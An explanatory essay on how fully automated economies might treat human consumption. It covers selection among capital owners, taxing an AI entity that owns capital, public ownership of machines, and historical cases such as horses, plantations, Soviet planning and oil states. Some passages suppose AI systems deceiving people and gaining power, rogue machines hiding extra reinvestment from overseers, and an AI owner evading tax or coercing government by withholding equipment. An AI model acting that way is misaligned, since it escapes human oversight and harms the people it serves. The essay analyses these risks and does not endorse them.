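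In both scenarios, unlike in the example of the saver and the spender, the consumer disappears along with the consumption. A mind that has removed its capacity for enjoyment can't start enjoying its wealth after 100 years, as the saver in principle could. Bostrom thought that only very large-scale coordination could stop this kind of evolution, and suggested what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a democratic world government, but it would have to be strong enough to prevent anyone from opting out.

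Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument about AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour AI systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines instead work for firms that people own and don't compete with people. Consumption disappears as a side effect of how the machines divide their output.

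The main reply to Hendrycks is that humans breed AI systems much as they breed dogs. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems vary and multiply, but argue that selection becomes less like natural selection the more that intelligent agents direct it. Breeders can select for docility and obedience, and they can plan ahead, which natural selection cannot. Even in a highly competitive market, buyers may prefer obedient systems. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they escaped human control and reproduced on their own.

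The abstract of a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his colleagues warn that AI systems could evolve much faster than organisms because they can pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design. They want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. But Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that such evolution is further away than they suggest.

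The comparison with breeding is convincing for today's AI systems, since developers decide which models to train, copy and retire. It is also a fair objection to the assumption that machines install their own software. But breeders can select only for traits they can detect, and Ely and Szentes's rogue machines succeed because they are almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones. For example, a factory's overseer may not notice that it puts 1% more of its output into new factories than it should.

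Breeding also does not stop selection among owners. The saver's machines can be perfectly obedient and still crowd out the spender's, because the saver wants them to build more machines.

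## Taxing machine-owned capital to pay for human consumption

Even if most capital ends up with owners who spend almost nothing on people, a government could tax those owners and spend the money on people. Economists usually warn against taxing the ordinary return on capital because doing so discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood ask whether that advice would still hold under full automation. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital and treats the tax as a cost, while the government aims to collect as much of it as possible. They use the model to calculate how high the tax should be.

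### While people own the machines

Governments now rely heavily on taxing work. About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* puts labour's share of all government revenue in developed countries at nearly half.

Higher tax rates on labour couldn't make up for a vanishing labour share. By Korinek and Lockwood's formula, a labour tax can raise at most s/(1 + εs) of output, where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when labour earns 60% of income, but just under 5% when labour earns 5%, and reaching that lower limit takes a tax rate of 98%.

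Korinek and Lockwood favour a tax on consumption for the first of their two stages, when wages have disappeared but people still own the machines. Suppose one person owns 100 units of capital and another owns nothing. If the government taxes consumption at a constant 100% and shares the revenue equally, the owner can consume the equivalent of 75 units over time and the other person 25. At a rate of 300%, they get 62.5 and 37.5, and the gap keeps narrowing as the rate rises. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because an owner who waits a year before consuming pays the same rate.

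In practice, consumption tax rates this high would push people towards black markets and making things at home. Korinek and Lockwood find that once a government has reached the highest consumption tax it can enforce, it should tax capital as well and accept somewhat slower growth. It should also tax land and radio spectrum heavily, since a tax can't reduce the supply of either.

But a consumption tax applies to wealth only when somebody spends it. An owner who consumes 0.1% of their wealth a year would pay at most another 0.1% under a 100% consumption tax, however fast the wealth grew. For the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government can't tax what the AI entity spends for its own purposes. If the government could, a consumption tax would still work. The assumption is plausible because a data centre that an AI entity builds for its own purposes may look just like one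 it builds to increase production.

### The harvesting model

Because the government cannot tax consumption, it has to tax the capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare the capital to a growing tree, since the more the government harvests this year, the less is left to grow.

If the AI entity has K units of capital at the start of a year, it has AK at the end. Here A counts the machines that survive the year as well as the new output. The AK economy from the earlier examples, in which each unit yields 0.30 and loses 0.05 to wear, therefore has A = 1.25. Three things happen to this gross output:

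- The AI entity spends a share 1 − γ on its own ends, where γ is its discount factor.
- The government takes a fraction τ of the remaining γAK and gives it to people.
- Whatever is left becomes next year's capital, so capital grows by a factor of (1 − τ)γA.

The AI entity has logarithmic utility, the case of θ = 1 in the Ramsey rule. A tax makes reinvestment less rewarding, but it also leaves the AI entity poorer in later years. With θ = 1 these effects cancel, so the entity spends the same share whatever the tax rate.

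If people also have θ = 1, with a discount factor of β, the parts of their total utility that depend on the tax are

ln τ/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)².

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger slice every year, and the second is the cost of slower growth. The total is largest when (1 − β)/τ = β/(1 − τ), which gives

τ = 1 − β.

With β = 0.96, the best tax is 4%. Neither the productivity of the machines nor the patience of the AI entity affects it.

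Suppose γ is also 0.96 and the AI entity starts with 100 units of capital, which become 125. It spends 5 (4% of gross output) on its own ends, the tax gives people 4.8 (3.84%), and the remaining 115.2 (92.16%) becomes next year's capital. Capital therefore grows by about 15% a year. Without the tax it would grow by 20%, and people would get nothing.

People's share is larger than it seems, because 95 of the 125 units are last year's machines. People get 16% of the 30 units of new output. Similarly, the tax takes 4% of what the AI entity has left after its own spending, which is 24% of what it gained that year.

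If the government raised the tax from 4% to 5%, people would get a quarter more in the first year and stay ahead for 22 years. After that they would get less than if the tax had stayed at 4%, and the gap would keep growing.

The AI entity and people together use up 7.84% of gross output, so capital grows only if its net return is above about 8.5%. If machines were less productive and the return were 5%, the recommended tax would still be 4%, but capital and human consumption would both shrink by about 3% a year.

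### People who are less willing to wait

Korinek and Lockwood also calculate the best tax when people benefit less from becoming very rich. With θ raised from 1 to 2, and β = 0.96 and γA = 1.2 unchanged, they find a best tax of about 11%. They consider values of θ above 1 the most realistic.

Their formula also covers an AI system that a government or non-profit runs for people's benefit and that spends nothing on itself. With θ = 1, the system would give people a share 1 − β of gross output every year and reinvest the rest, without a tax. The table compares the outcomes from a starting capital of 100 units.

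| | AI entity's own spending, first year | Human consumption, first year | Growth per year | Human consumption after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 5 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 4% tax (θ = 1) | 5 | 4.8 | 15.2% | 335 |
| 10.6% tax (θ = 2) | 5 | 12.7 | 7.3% | 106 |
| AI that serves people (θ = 1) | 0 | 5 | 20% | 1,187 |

In the first year, people would receive about as much from an AI entity that pays a 4% tax as from an AI system that serves them. After 30 years, the system that serves them would provide three and a half times as much, because nobody would have been diverting 4% of gross output to other ends.

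People would also be better off if an AI entity spent less on its own ends. If γ were 0.999, it would spend almost nothing on itself, and a 4% tax would leave capital growing by nearly 20% a year. Thrifty owners crowd out human consumption in the selection models, but here they make human consumption grow faster, as long as they pay the tax.

### Whether an owner of everything would pay

The economist Matthew Weinzierl questioned this condition in his discussion of a draft of the paper, *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), which separates two versions of the second stage. If humans are still in charge of AI, he sees little difficulty in taxing capital, because slower investment would matter little when there is so much abundance, and most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits. He thinks they do so partly because taxing the owners of capital makes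 the economic system seem legitimate, a benefit that standard tax theory leaves out.

If humans are not in charge, he doesn't see why AI would "allow" them to tax it. Korinek and Lockwood's model shows how much a government with the power to tax should take, but not how it would keep that power, because the model's AI entity can't hide capital, move it abroad or refuse to pay. The entity would have a strong reason to try, since without the tax it would have 3.4 times as much capital after 30 years. An owner that produces everything could also put pressure on the government by withholding the tax office's computers and the army's equipment.

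Taxing capital could be difficult even with humans in charge. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on the corporate income tax, which already applies to nonhuman legal entities. But companies can deduct wear on their equipment and interest on their debts from that tax's base, which roughly exempts the ordinary return on capital. Korinek and Lockwood also note that AI companies that reinvest most of their surplus might report little taxable profit, so a harvesting tax would have to cover everything the AI entity accumulates.

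The law would also need to specify who owes the tax. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites a legal analysis by Oberson, which concludes that making AI systems liable for tax is unworkable and that the duty must fall on the identifiable people or legal entities that own them. That works for a data centre owned by a company with human shareholders, but not for an AI entity that nobody owns, unless the law first treats that entity as something like a company.

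Owners can also move capital to countries with lower taxes, or shift their profits there on paper. Trammell and Patel therefore think that, unless the rich became far more generous, only a global tax on capital with higher rates for the rich could prevent extreme inequality after full automation. If only one country taxed capital, it would fall behind even if no capital moved. If two countries started with equal capital and only one charged the 4% tax, the taxing country would have 23% of their combined capital after 30 years.

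*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that, for a country's own population, income that goes to an autonomous AI is no different from income that goes to foreigners. Many countries may therefore face a similar problem while humans are still in charge, because foreign companies own the AI that their economies rely on. *Token Taxes* proposes a surcharge on each use of an AI model, which a government could collect where people use the model instead of where its computers are. The surcharge would help a country whose people buy AI services from abroad, but it would raise little from an AI entity that works mostly for itself, because such an entity makes few sales.

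The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, objects that taxes on capital hurt workers by reducing investment, which lowers productivity and wages. This matters during the transition, and Korinek and Lockwood themselves advise against taxing computing hardware and robots while people still direct investment. After full automation, there are no wages to protect. Slower growth is still a drawback, but the harvesting model already includes it.

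Weinzierl also has doubts about how governments would spend the money. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government pays everybody the same amount, like a universal basic income. Weinzierl suspects that this would do too little to help societies cope with the loss of work. He would prefer large subsidies for work, including tasks that people find meaningful but that earn little today. Korinek and Lockwood mention work subsidies in a footnote, citing earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs, who found such subsidies worthwhile only if work has benefits that people overlook when choosing whether to work, such as social contact, political stability or daily structure.

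### Owning machines instead of taxing them

Governments could also buy a share of the machines while people still control the economy. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, could hold shares in AI companies and pay the returns to the public. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns modest returns, but if AI transforms the economy, the fund's income rises as wage tax revenue falls. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.) Such a fund can also buy shares that ordinary savers can't. Trammell and Patel note that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in the private AI company xAI, but an American with a standard workplace pension can't.

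A fund would have to be very large to replace the tax. Suppose it owned 10% of the capital in the example and paid out 4% of its gross output each year. In the first year, people would get 0.5 units, compared with 4.8 from the tax. The fund's payments would grow by 20% a year instead of 15.2%, because the fund doesn't take anything from other owners, but they would take about 56 years to catch up. To match the tax from the start, the fund would need to own 96% of all capital.

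The fund's share of capital might also shrink, like the spender's in the earlier example. If all the other owners spent only 0.1% of their gross output, it would fall from 10% to about 0.2% in a century.

A state could build up such a fund without spending cash. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes, which would give the public ownership in AI companies. For example, a company with 90 shares could issue 10 more to the state, which would then own 10% of it even if the company had never reported a profit. But a shareholder with 10% can't force a company to pay dividends. If the company reinvested all its profits, the state could raise money only by selling its shares. To receive regular income while keeping them, it would need either a controlling stake or a legal right to payments.

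The same survey of redistributive policies predicts that income from computing hardware and robots will eventually make up nearly all income, if AI serves human aims. It concludes that only policies aimed at the ownership of these machines, or at the income from them, would reduce inequality for long. It favours both a basic income that rises with capital income and universal basic capital, which gives each person a stake of their own. People might sell their stakes and end up with nothing. They couldn't sell a share in a public fund, but the fund would help them only as long as the government paid out, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes may have little reason to keep paying.

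Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share any exceptionally large future gains. These clauses depend on companies choosing to make the promise, and probably on courts enforcing it.

Public ownership relies on courts too, since an AI entity powerful enough to refuse a tax could also ignore a shareholder's claim to dividends. But a state that bought control of the machines early enough could prevent an AI entity from owning everything, whereas the harvesting tax begins only once an AI entity already does.

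## Historical cases of populations treated as an expense

A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes might stop providing for them. History gives some idea of how likely that is, though no economy has ever been fully automated. Slaveholders fed people for the sake of their work, Soviet planners held consumption down to build machines, and some oil states hardly need most of their citizens to produce anything. The closest technical precedent is the working horse, which engines replaced almost completely.

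### Horses after the tractor

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Their numbers fell by 44% from 1920 to 1940, by 46% in the 1940s and by 57% from 1950 to 1958. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million, according to 1954 farm census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026).

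The economist Wassily Leontief thought workers might become obsolete as horses had. Horses were still indispensable for farming, transport and war in 1910, after decades of rapid technological progress, but by 1960 they were obsolete in all three. In a 1982 essay that Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) revisits, he also warned that an economy could suffer when displaced workers had less to spend, a problem that horses didn't pose because they bought nothing. His forecast has not come true so far, and American unemployment has mostly stayed well below its 1982 peak.

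*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay by tim h, who describes himself as an economist, explains why horses lasted as long as they did. A horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, yet canals did not put most horses out of work, because cheaper transport meant more goods to move. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 to one within three years. But passengers and freight still had to get to the station, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Canals and railways took over some of the horses' work and created new work for them, but the petrol engine eventually took over nearly all of it.

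Tractors took decades to replace horses and mules on American farms. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* found that most American farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor.

Comparative advantage did not save the horse. In tim h's example, a horse can plough one acre a day, while a tractor can plough five or haul 50 ton-miles of freight. A horse that ploughs an acre frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles, but if that haulage earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer does better without the horse. Cheaper feed did not save the horse either, although the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. In a discussion below the essay, tim h suggests that the other costs of a horse, such as stabling, vets and the farmer's time, probably did not fall in the same way. People who need housing on expensive land could have a similar problem in an economy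 where food was almost free.

Some owners kept horses that were no longer profitable. In 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses killed only about 19,000 horses and mules for animal food, equal to 6% of that year's decline in the horse and mule population. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this partly to farmers' attachment to their animals. By 1956 the figure was 185,000, or nearly half of that year's decline, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. About two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year. Affection slowed the decline but led few farmers to breed replacements. Americans still keep more than six million horses, mostly for riding, racing and company, so horses survive mainly as consumer goods.

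The comparison with people fails because horses owned none of the tractors, land or hay and couldn't vote. Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, estimate that farm mechanisation raised American GDP by more than 8%, and all of that gain went to people. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that people differ from horses in three other ways: AI isn't a perfect substitute for them, as engines were for horses; they can use new technology to become more productive; and they own the AI systems and will spend the gains. Full automation rules out the first argument by definition and makes the second irrelevant, since machines no longer need a person to use them. The third holds, but only for people who own something or can tax those who do.

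### Rations on slave plantations

Slave owners decided what their slaves ate, as horse owners did for their horses. The plantation was the nearest historical equivalent of von Neumann's growth model, in which workers' food is an input like seed. The usual weekly ration for a field hand in the American South was about a peck of cornmeal and three or four pounds of pork. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that slaves' food supplied more than 4,000 calories a day. Richard Sutch and other critics disputed how varied and nourishing the diet was, and pointed out that heavy field work uses a lot of energy. Whatever the quality of the diet, an owner who starved field hands would have harvested less cotton.

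Children too young to work did much worse. Richard Steckel studied the heights recorded on the manifests of ships that carried slaves along the American coast. In *A Peculiar Population* (1986), he found that young slave children were among the shortest ever measured, in about the bottom 1% by modern standards. Nearly half died before the age of five, roughly twice the rate for the American population. Those who survived began to catch up at about ten, when they started regular work and got more meat, and as adults they were almost as tall as free Americans.

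Slave owners fed young children partly because the children would later work or could be sold. Suppose that raising a child costs 20 a year for ten years, that the grown slave then produces 60 a year above the cost of their own upkeep for 30 years, and that the owner could otherwise earn 10% a year by lending the money. Valued at the child's birth, the upbringing costs 123 and the later surplus is worth 218, so the owner gains by raising the child. If a machine cuts the surplus to 30 a year, its value at birth falls to 109 and the owner loses money. Owners can therefore lose their financial reason to feed children well before adult slaves stop producing more than their upkeep costs.

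The cost of replacing enslaved workers also affected how slaveholders treated them. When the Atlantic slave trade supplied captives cheaply, many Caribbean planters found it more profitable to work people to death and buy others than to raise children. The United States banned the import of slaves in 1808, which made those born in the country more valuable. Its slave population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to almost four million in 1860.

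Slaves who could no longer work were only an expense to their owners, and lawmakers expected owners to try to avoid paying it. When Virginia made it easier to free slaves in 1782, the law required owners to keep supporting anyone they freed who was over 45 or unfit to work.

Slaves, unlike horses, could run away, work slowly, grow some of their own food and rebel, so owners had reasons besides physical output to keep rations from falling too far. After emancipation, freed people in the South cut their working hours by roughly a third, according to Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, and could still support themselves, however poorly, by selling their labour or farming for a share of the crop. In a fully automated economy, freedom alone would not provide an income, because employers would not need people's labour.

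### Soviet industrialisation and the Feldman model

Soviet planners, unlike slaveholders, said that they were building an economy for the people whose consumption they restricted. Grigory Feldman, an economist at the state planning agency, set out the reasoning in 1928, and Evsey Domar made it known in the West in the 1950s. In Feldman's model, one set of factories makes consumer goods and another makes machines. New machines can go to either set but can't move afterwards, and they never wear out. Let I be the yearly output of machines, γ the share of them that goes back into making machines, and V the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. Then

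growth rate of I = γ/V

and

yearly increase in consumption = (1 − γ)I/V.

A higher γ means fewer new consumer-goods factories this year but more machines to build them with later. In the table, V is 4, the economy starts with 80 units of consumption and 20 of machines, and growth is continuous.

| Share of new machines that make machines | Consumption after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
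|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 103 | 132 | 217 | 359 |
| 50% | 97 | 130 | 304 | 910 |
| 80% | 89 | 112 | 348 | 2,092 |
| 100% | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

People are worse off under the 80% plan than under the 20% plan until the fifteenth year, but much better off by the thirtieth. Under the 100% plan, the output of machines grows about 1,800-fold, but consumption never rises. People gain only if the planners eventually lower γ, and nothing in the technology requires them to.

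Consumption fell in the Soviet Union, although it does not fall in any row of the table. From 1929 the state forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain to feed the cities and pay for foreign machinery. An estimated five to nine million people died in the famine of 1932–33, while the state continued to export grain. It also rationed food by people's usefulness to the plan, giving the most to workers in priority factories and no ration cards to peasants.

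Scholars disagree about how much consumption had recovered by the end of the decade. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that consumption per head was by then a fifth or more above its 1928 level. Most of the gain went to people in the cities, including peasants who had moved there. Abram Bergson's older estimates had shown little or no improvement. Allen credited part of the recovery to heavy investment in machine-building, much as Feldman's model predicts. He thought collectivisation had added little to growth, which would mean the famine did little to speed up industrialisation.

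After the war, and especially after Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet government put more into housing, food and consumer goods. The machine-building industry was now large enough to make this possible. The government also needed factory workers to turn up and make an effort, and it had reason to fear unrest. In 1962, a rise in meat and butter prices set off a strike in the city of Novocherkassk, where soldiers shot more than 20 protesters. The government then kept official meat prices frozen for most of the Soviet Union's remaining years, and from the 1970s it imported large amounts of grain, much of it to feed livestock. Full automation would remove the need for willing workers, but a government might still fear unrest, at least while its soldiers were human.

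Household consumption in China grew quickly even as its share of GDP fell. Households consumed about half of GDP in the early 1980s, about 35% in 2010 and a little under 40% in recent years, compared with about 68% in the United States. The share was low partly because banks paid savers very little and lent cheaply to industry, weak pensions and health insurance made families save more, and local officials won promotion by delivering growth. The economy still grew by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2010, or about seventeenfold, so household consumption grew roughly twelvefold.

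The share has partly recovered since 2010, and a common explanation is that the supply of cheap rural labour was running out, so employers had to raise wages. If machines could replace workers, a labour shortage would not force wages up in this way. Chinese workers in 2000 could expect to benefit from high investment because the new factories would need people, but workers in an automated economy with the same investment rate would have no such assurance.

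### States that live on oil and minerals

Some governments, known as rentier states, get much of their income from sources such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use these states to argue that AI would change governments' incentives. Most modern governments, they reason, pay for schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A government that lives on oil gains little from educating anyone except the few people it needs to extract the oil. If AI replaced most workers, every government would depend on taxing AI companies and would have the same incentives as a rentier state. Drago and Laine conclude that much of the economy could eventually "run in loops that avoid human consumers entirely".

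The Democratic Republic of Congo has been cited as a case of a population treated as an expense, but it is a weak example. The country has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. However, minerals still in the ground earn a government nothing, and the Congo has also suffered long wars.

The revenue figures Drago and Laine cite also fit their argument less well than they suggest. Natural resources supply about a third of state revenue in the Congo, 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Dependence on resources can't fully explain how states treat their citizens, because the Congo and Norway are almost equally dependent with opposite results, and Saudi Arabia, the most dependent of the three, spends heavily on its citizens.

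Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms politics at all. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic. He suggested that their governments could use oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Economists separately debate whether oil crowds out other industries. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, says that experience in Norway, Chile and Australia does not support the claim that it does.

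Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that poor and undemocratic countries may depend on oil because they have little other industry. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for rising resource income to make a country more authoritarian. In 2014, Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harm to democracy appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's political effect depends on who controls the income from it.

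All of this research is about democracy, but autocracies can also provide for their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, looked at welfare directly. They compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most of the population still lives in abject poverty. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which began to earn much from oil only in the mid-1990s, nearly 30 years after Oman. But even a small part of $8,000 a person could have paid for clean water and vaccines. The growth models suggest that supporting people might cost a rich automated economy only a small share of its output, but Equatorial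 Guinea shows that rulers don't always pay for basic welfare even when they can easily afford it.

Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to neglect their people unless neglect threatens their hold on power. The Sultan of Oman faced an armed rebellion in the south in the early 1970s, and other Gulf monarchies have also faced threats. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on jobs, housing and benefits.

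Drago and Laine accept this explanation but think it gives little comfort, because rulers who have bought off their people can return to repression later, and AI could help them detect plots and put down uprisings with drones. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) gives some support to the worry about surveillance, citing evidence that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems in response to unrest and that these systems reduce it.

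Norway provides for its people for different reasons. Its sovereign wealth fund is worth over $300,000 per person, but the country was already a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts when it discovered oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly democratic ones avoided the damage. The quality of a country's institutions before automation is complete may therefore matter a great deal. Still, Norway doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need its citizens, because about 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, most of which depend on people who work and spend.

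The Gulf states are a closer test of whether people can live well without being needed as workers. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, often for low wages and with no right to stay once their jobs end. Citizens, whose labour the economy could largely do without, get free health care, subsidised housing and comfortable government jobs. Foreign workers can be essential as a group but easy to replace individually, while citizens can be hard to ignore even if they aren't productive. This is the best evidence that people can live well without being needed as workers, but it comes from small populations sharing large incomes, and other people still do the work.

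Drago and Laine argue that AI would probably be harder on citizens than oil has been. Oil runs out, so oil states have some incentive to develop other industries and train people for them, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. AI would keep improving, and it could replace officials and soldiers as well as oil workers.

### Colonised peoples

Carvalho thinks earlier rounds of automation may not be the best guide to what AI will do. He sees the closest precedent for the worst case in what colonialism did to indigenous societies, though he presents this outcome as a tail risk, not a forecast. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed rituals, hunting and fishing, and traditional political institutions. Many communities could no longer produce and live as they had for thousands of years, and they struggled to join the new economy that had displaced their own.

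He fears that AI could set off a similar loss of ability. Suppose that an AI system goes from outperforming half of human programmers to outperforming 85%, as one system did between its first and second versions. Fewer students then think it worth learning to program, so the next version may outperform 95% of the next group without having improved. Younger people also see fewer adults with skills worth copying. The argument matters most during the transition to full automation, after which machines can do everything. But even then, people who had lost the ability to farm, build or run machines could not provide for themselves if the owners of the machines stopped supplying them.

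Colonisation is also the clearest historical case of people being in the way of others' use of resources. The historian Patrick Wolfe, whom Carvalho cites, contrasted indigenous Americans, who stood between settlers and the land, with slaves, who made their owners richer as their numbers grew. Settlers could bring in other people to do the work, so they had no reason to feed the indigenous people, and they drove out or killed many of them. Korinek's example of machines that compete with people for land leads to a similar conflict, but his machines can get the land by buying it, while settlers mostly took it by force or through treaties they later broke.

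The analogy is weaker where people control the state. Indigenous peoples faced foreign governments in which they had no vote and whose courts seldom protected their property, and epidemics had often already killed much of their population. Citizens of a democracy start with more protection, though they could lose it as their country automates its economy.

### The people rulers still needed

Every ruler in these cases still depended on some people, though not always on the ones who suffered. Slaveholders needed slaves to work and white men to guard them. Stalin needed engineers, factory workers and police. Settler governments needed settlers. Gulf rulers need foreign labour, and the president of Equatorial Guinea needs the security services, which make up almost all of the state. Even farmers who got rid of their horses still needed other people to buy their crops.

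Carvalho argues that a feudal lord specialised in violence and couldn't grow his own food, so he needed peasants, as well as a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith. Custom gave him obligations to them in return. Carvalho then imagines a wealthy family in a later economy converting its car factory to build robots, which grow its food and run its household. The family would need no workers or customers, and a government would have no sales or wages to tax.

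New weapons have changed how much rulers need ordinary people as soldiers before. Drago and Laine, citing McInnes and colleagues, write that bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, which concentrated power in their hands. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and inequality then fell. Carvalho gives a later example from Japan, where conscripted peasants with modern rifles made the samurai's swordsmanship useless and ended their privileged position. In both cases the new weapons made ordinary people more useful to rulers, but autonomous weapons could make them less useful.

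Human soldiers can also disobey. In August 1991, hardline Soviet leaders tried to seize power and ordered commandos to storm the Russian parliament building. The commandos refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

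## Measurements of what people consume and what competes with it

Current statistics can show whether machines have begun to crowd out human consumption and how much of the world's energy and land people use, but not how a fully automated economy would treat people.

### Consumption has held up while wages have not

Household consumption made up 67.9% of American GDP in 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's table *Shares of gross domestic product* (FRED, 2025). The share stayed between 66.6% and 68.6% from 2001 to 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, households spent at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion, according to FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). That is still roughly 68% of GDP, which is about $33 trillion. Worldwide, the share is lower, at around 55 to 57% according to the World Bank, partly because China's is low. The world average has moved by only a few percentage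 points since the 1970s. These figures exclude what governments provide directly, such as schooling, so total human consumption is somewhat higher.

The American consumption share has changed a lot in emergencies. It rose to 81.8% in 1932, when investment had collapsed and most people were worse off. It then fell from 69.3% in 1940 to 48.4% in 1944, because the government wanted tanks and aircraft. But output grew so fast that official figures still show total consumption about 10% higher in 1944 than in 1940, after inflation. (The economic historian Robert Higgs disputes this, arguing that price controls hid shortages and worse quality.) So a government with another objective can cut the consumption share by about 20 points in four years, and people may still end up with about as much as before.

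The American labour share has been falling for decades, unlike the consumption share. Measures of the labour share differ mainly in how they treat the self-employed and which parts of the economy they cover.

| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits, share of US income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | About 58% (1970) |
| Labour share, US businesses outside farming | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) | Over 64% (2001) |
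| Labour share, US, with the self-employed | 55.8% | |
| Labour share, world, with the self-employed | About 53% | |
| Household consumption, share of US GDP | About 68% (third quarter of 2026) | 60.3% (1970) |

The first row comes from Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal article. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the 53.0% in the second row is the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published a lower figure, 52.8%, for the second quarter, but has presumably revised it upwards. The next two rows are International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates, taken from Kıvanç's *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53* (2026). Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that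 the ILO counts part of what the self-employed earn as pay for work.

Since 1970, employees' share of American income has fallen by about eight percentage points, and the consumption share has risen by about as much. The amount by which consumption exceeds employees' pay has grown from about 2% of the economy to about 18%. Pensions, public benefits, dividends and business income cover much of the difference. People also save less. The saving rate was 4.1% in October, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), compared with more than 10% in 1970.

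This is fairly good evidence that total consumption doesn't have to fall when wages fall, but it is little evidence about what happens to people who have only wages to live on. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of American earners accounted for about half of all consumer spending.

AI can't have caused most of the fall in the labour share, which began in the 1970s and sped up in the 2000s. The Wall Street Journal article lists cheaper computers, imports from China, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the rise of very large firms as causes. AI may have contributed recently. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis suggests in the article that AI can lower the labour share without destroying jobs, if it takes over tasks that used to earn people high salaries. The AI boom also shifts income towards companies that employ few people. Alphabet earned about six times as much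 as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff.

Part of the fall in labour's share of income comes from how statisticians count, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now take their pay as business profits, which the Commerce Department doesn't treat as labour income. Some of what workers have lost also didn't go to owners. The economist Ray Perryman writes in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026) that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of income covers wear on equipment, and that computers and software wear out quickly. After subtracting wear and taxes, he puts the share going to profits, interest and rents at 22.6%, up from about 17% in 2000.

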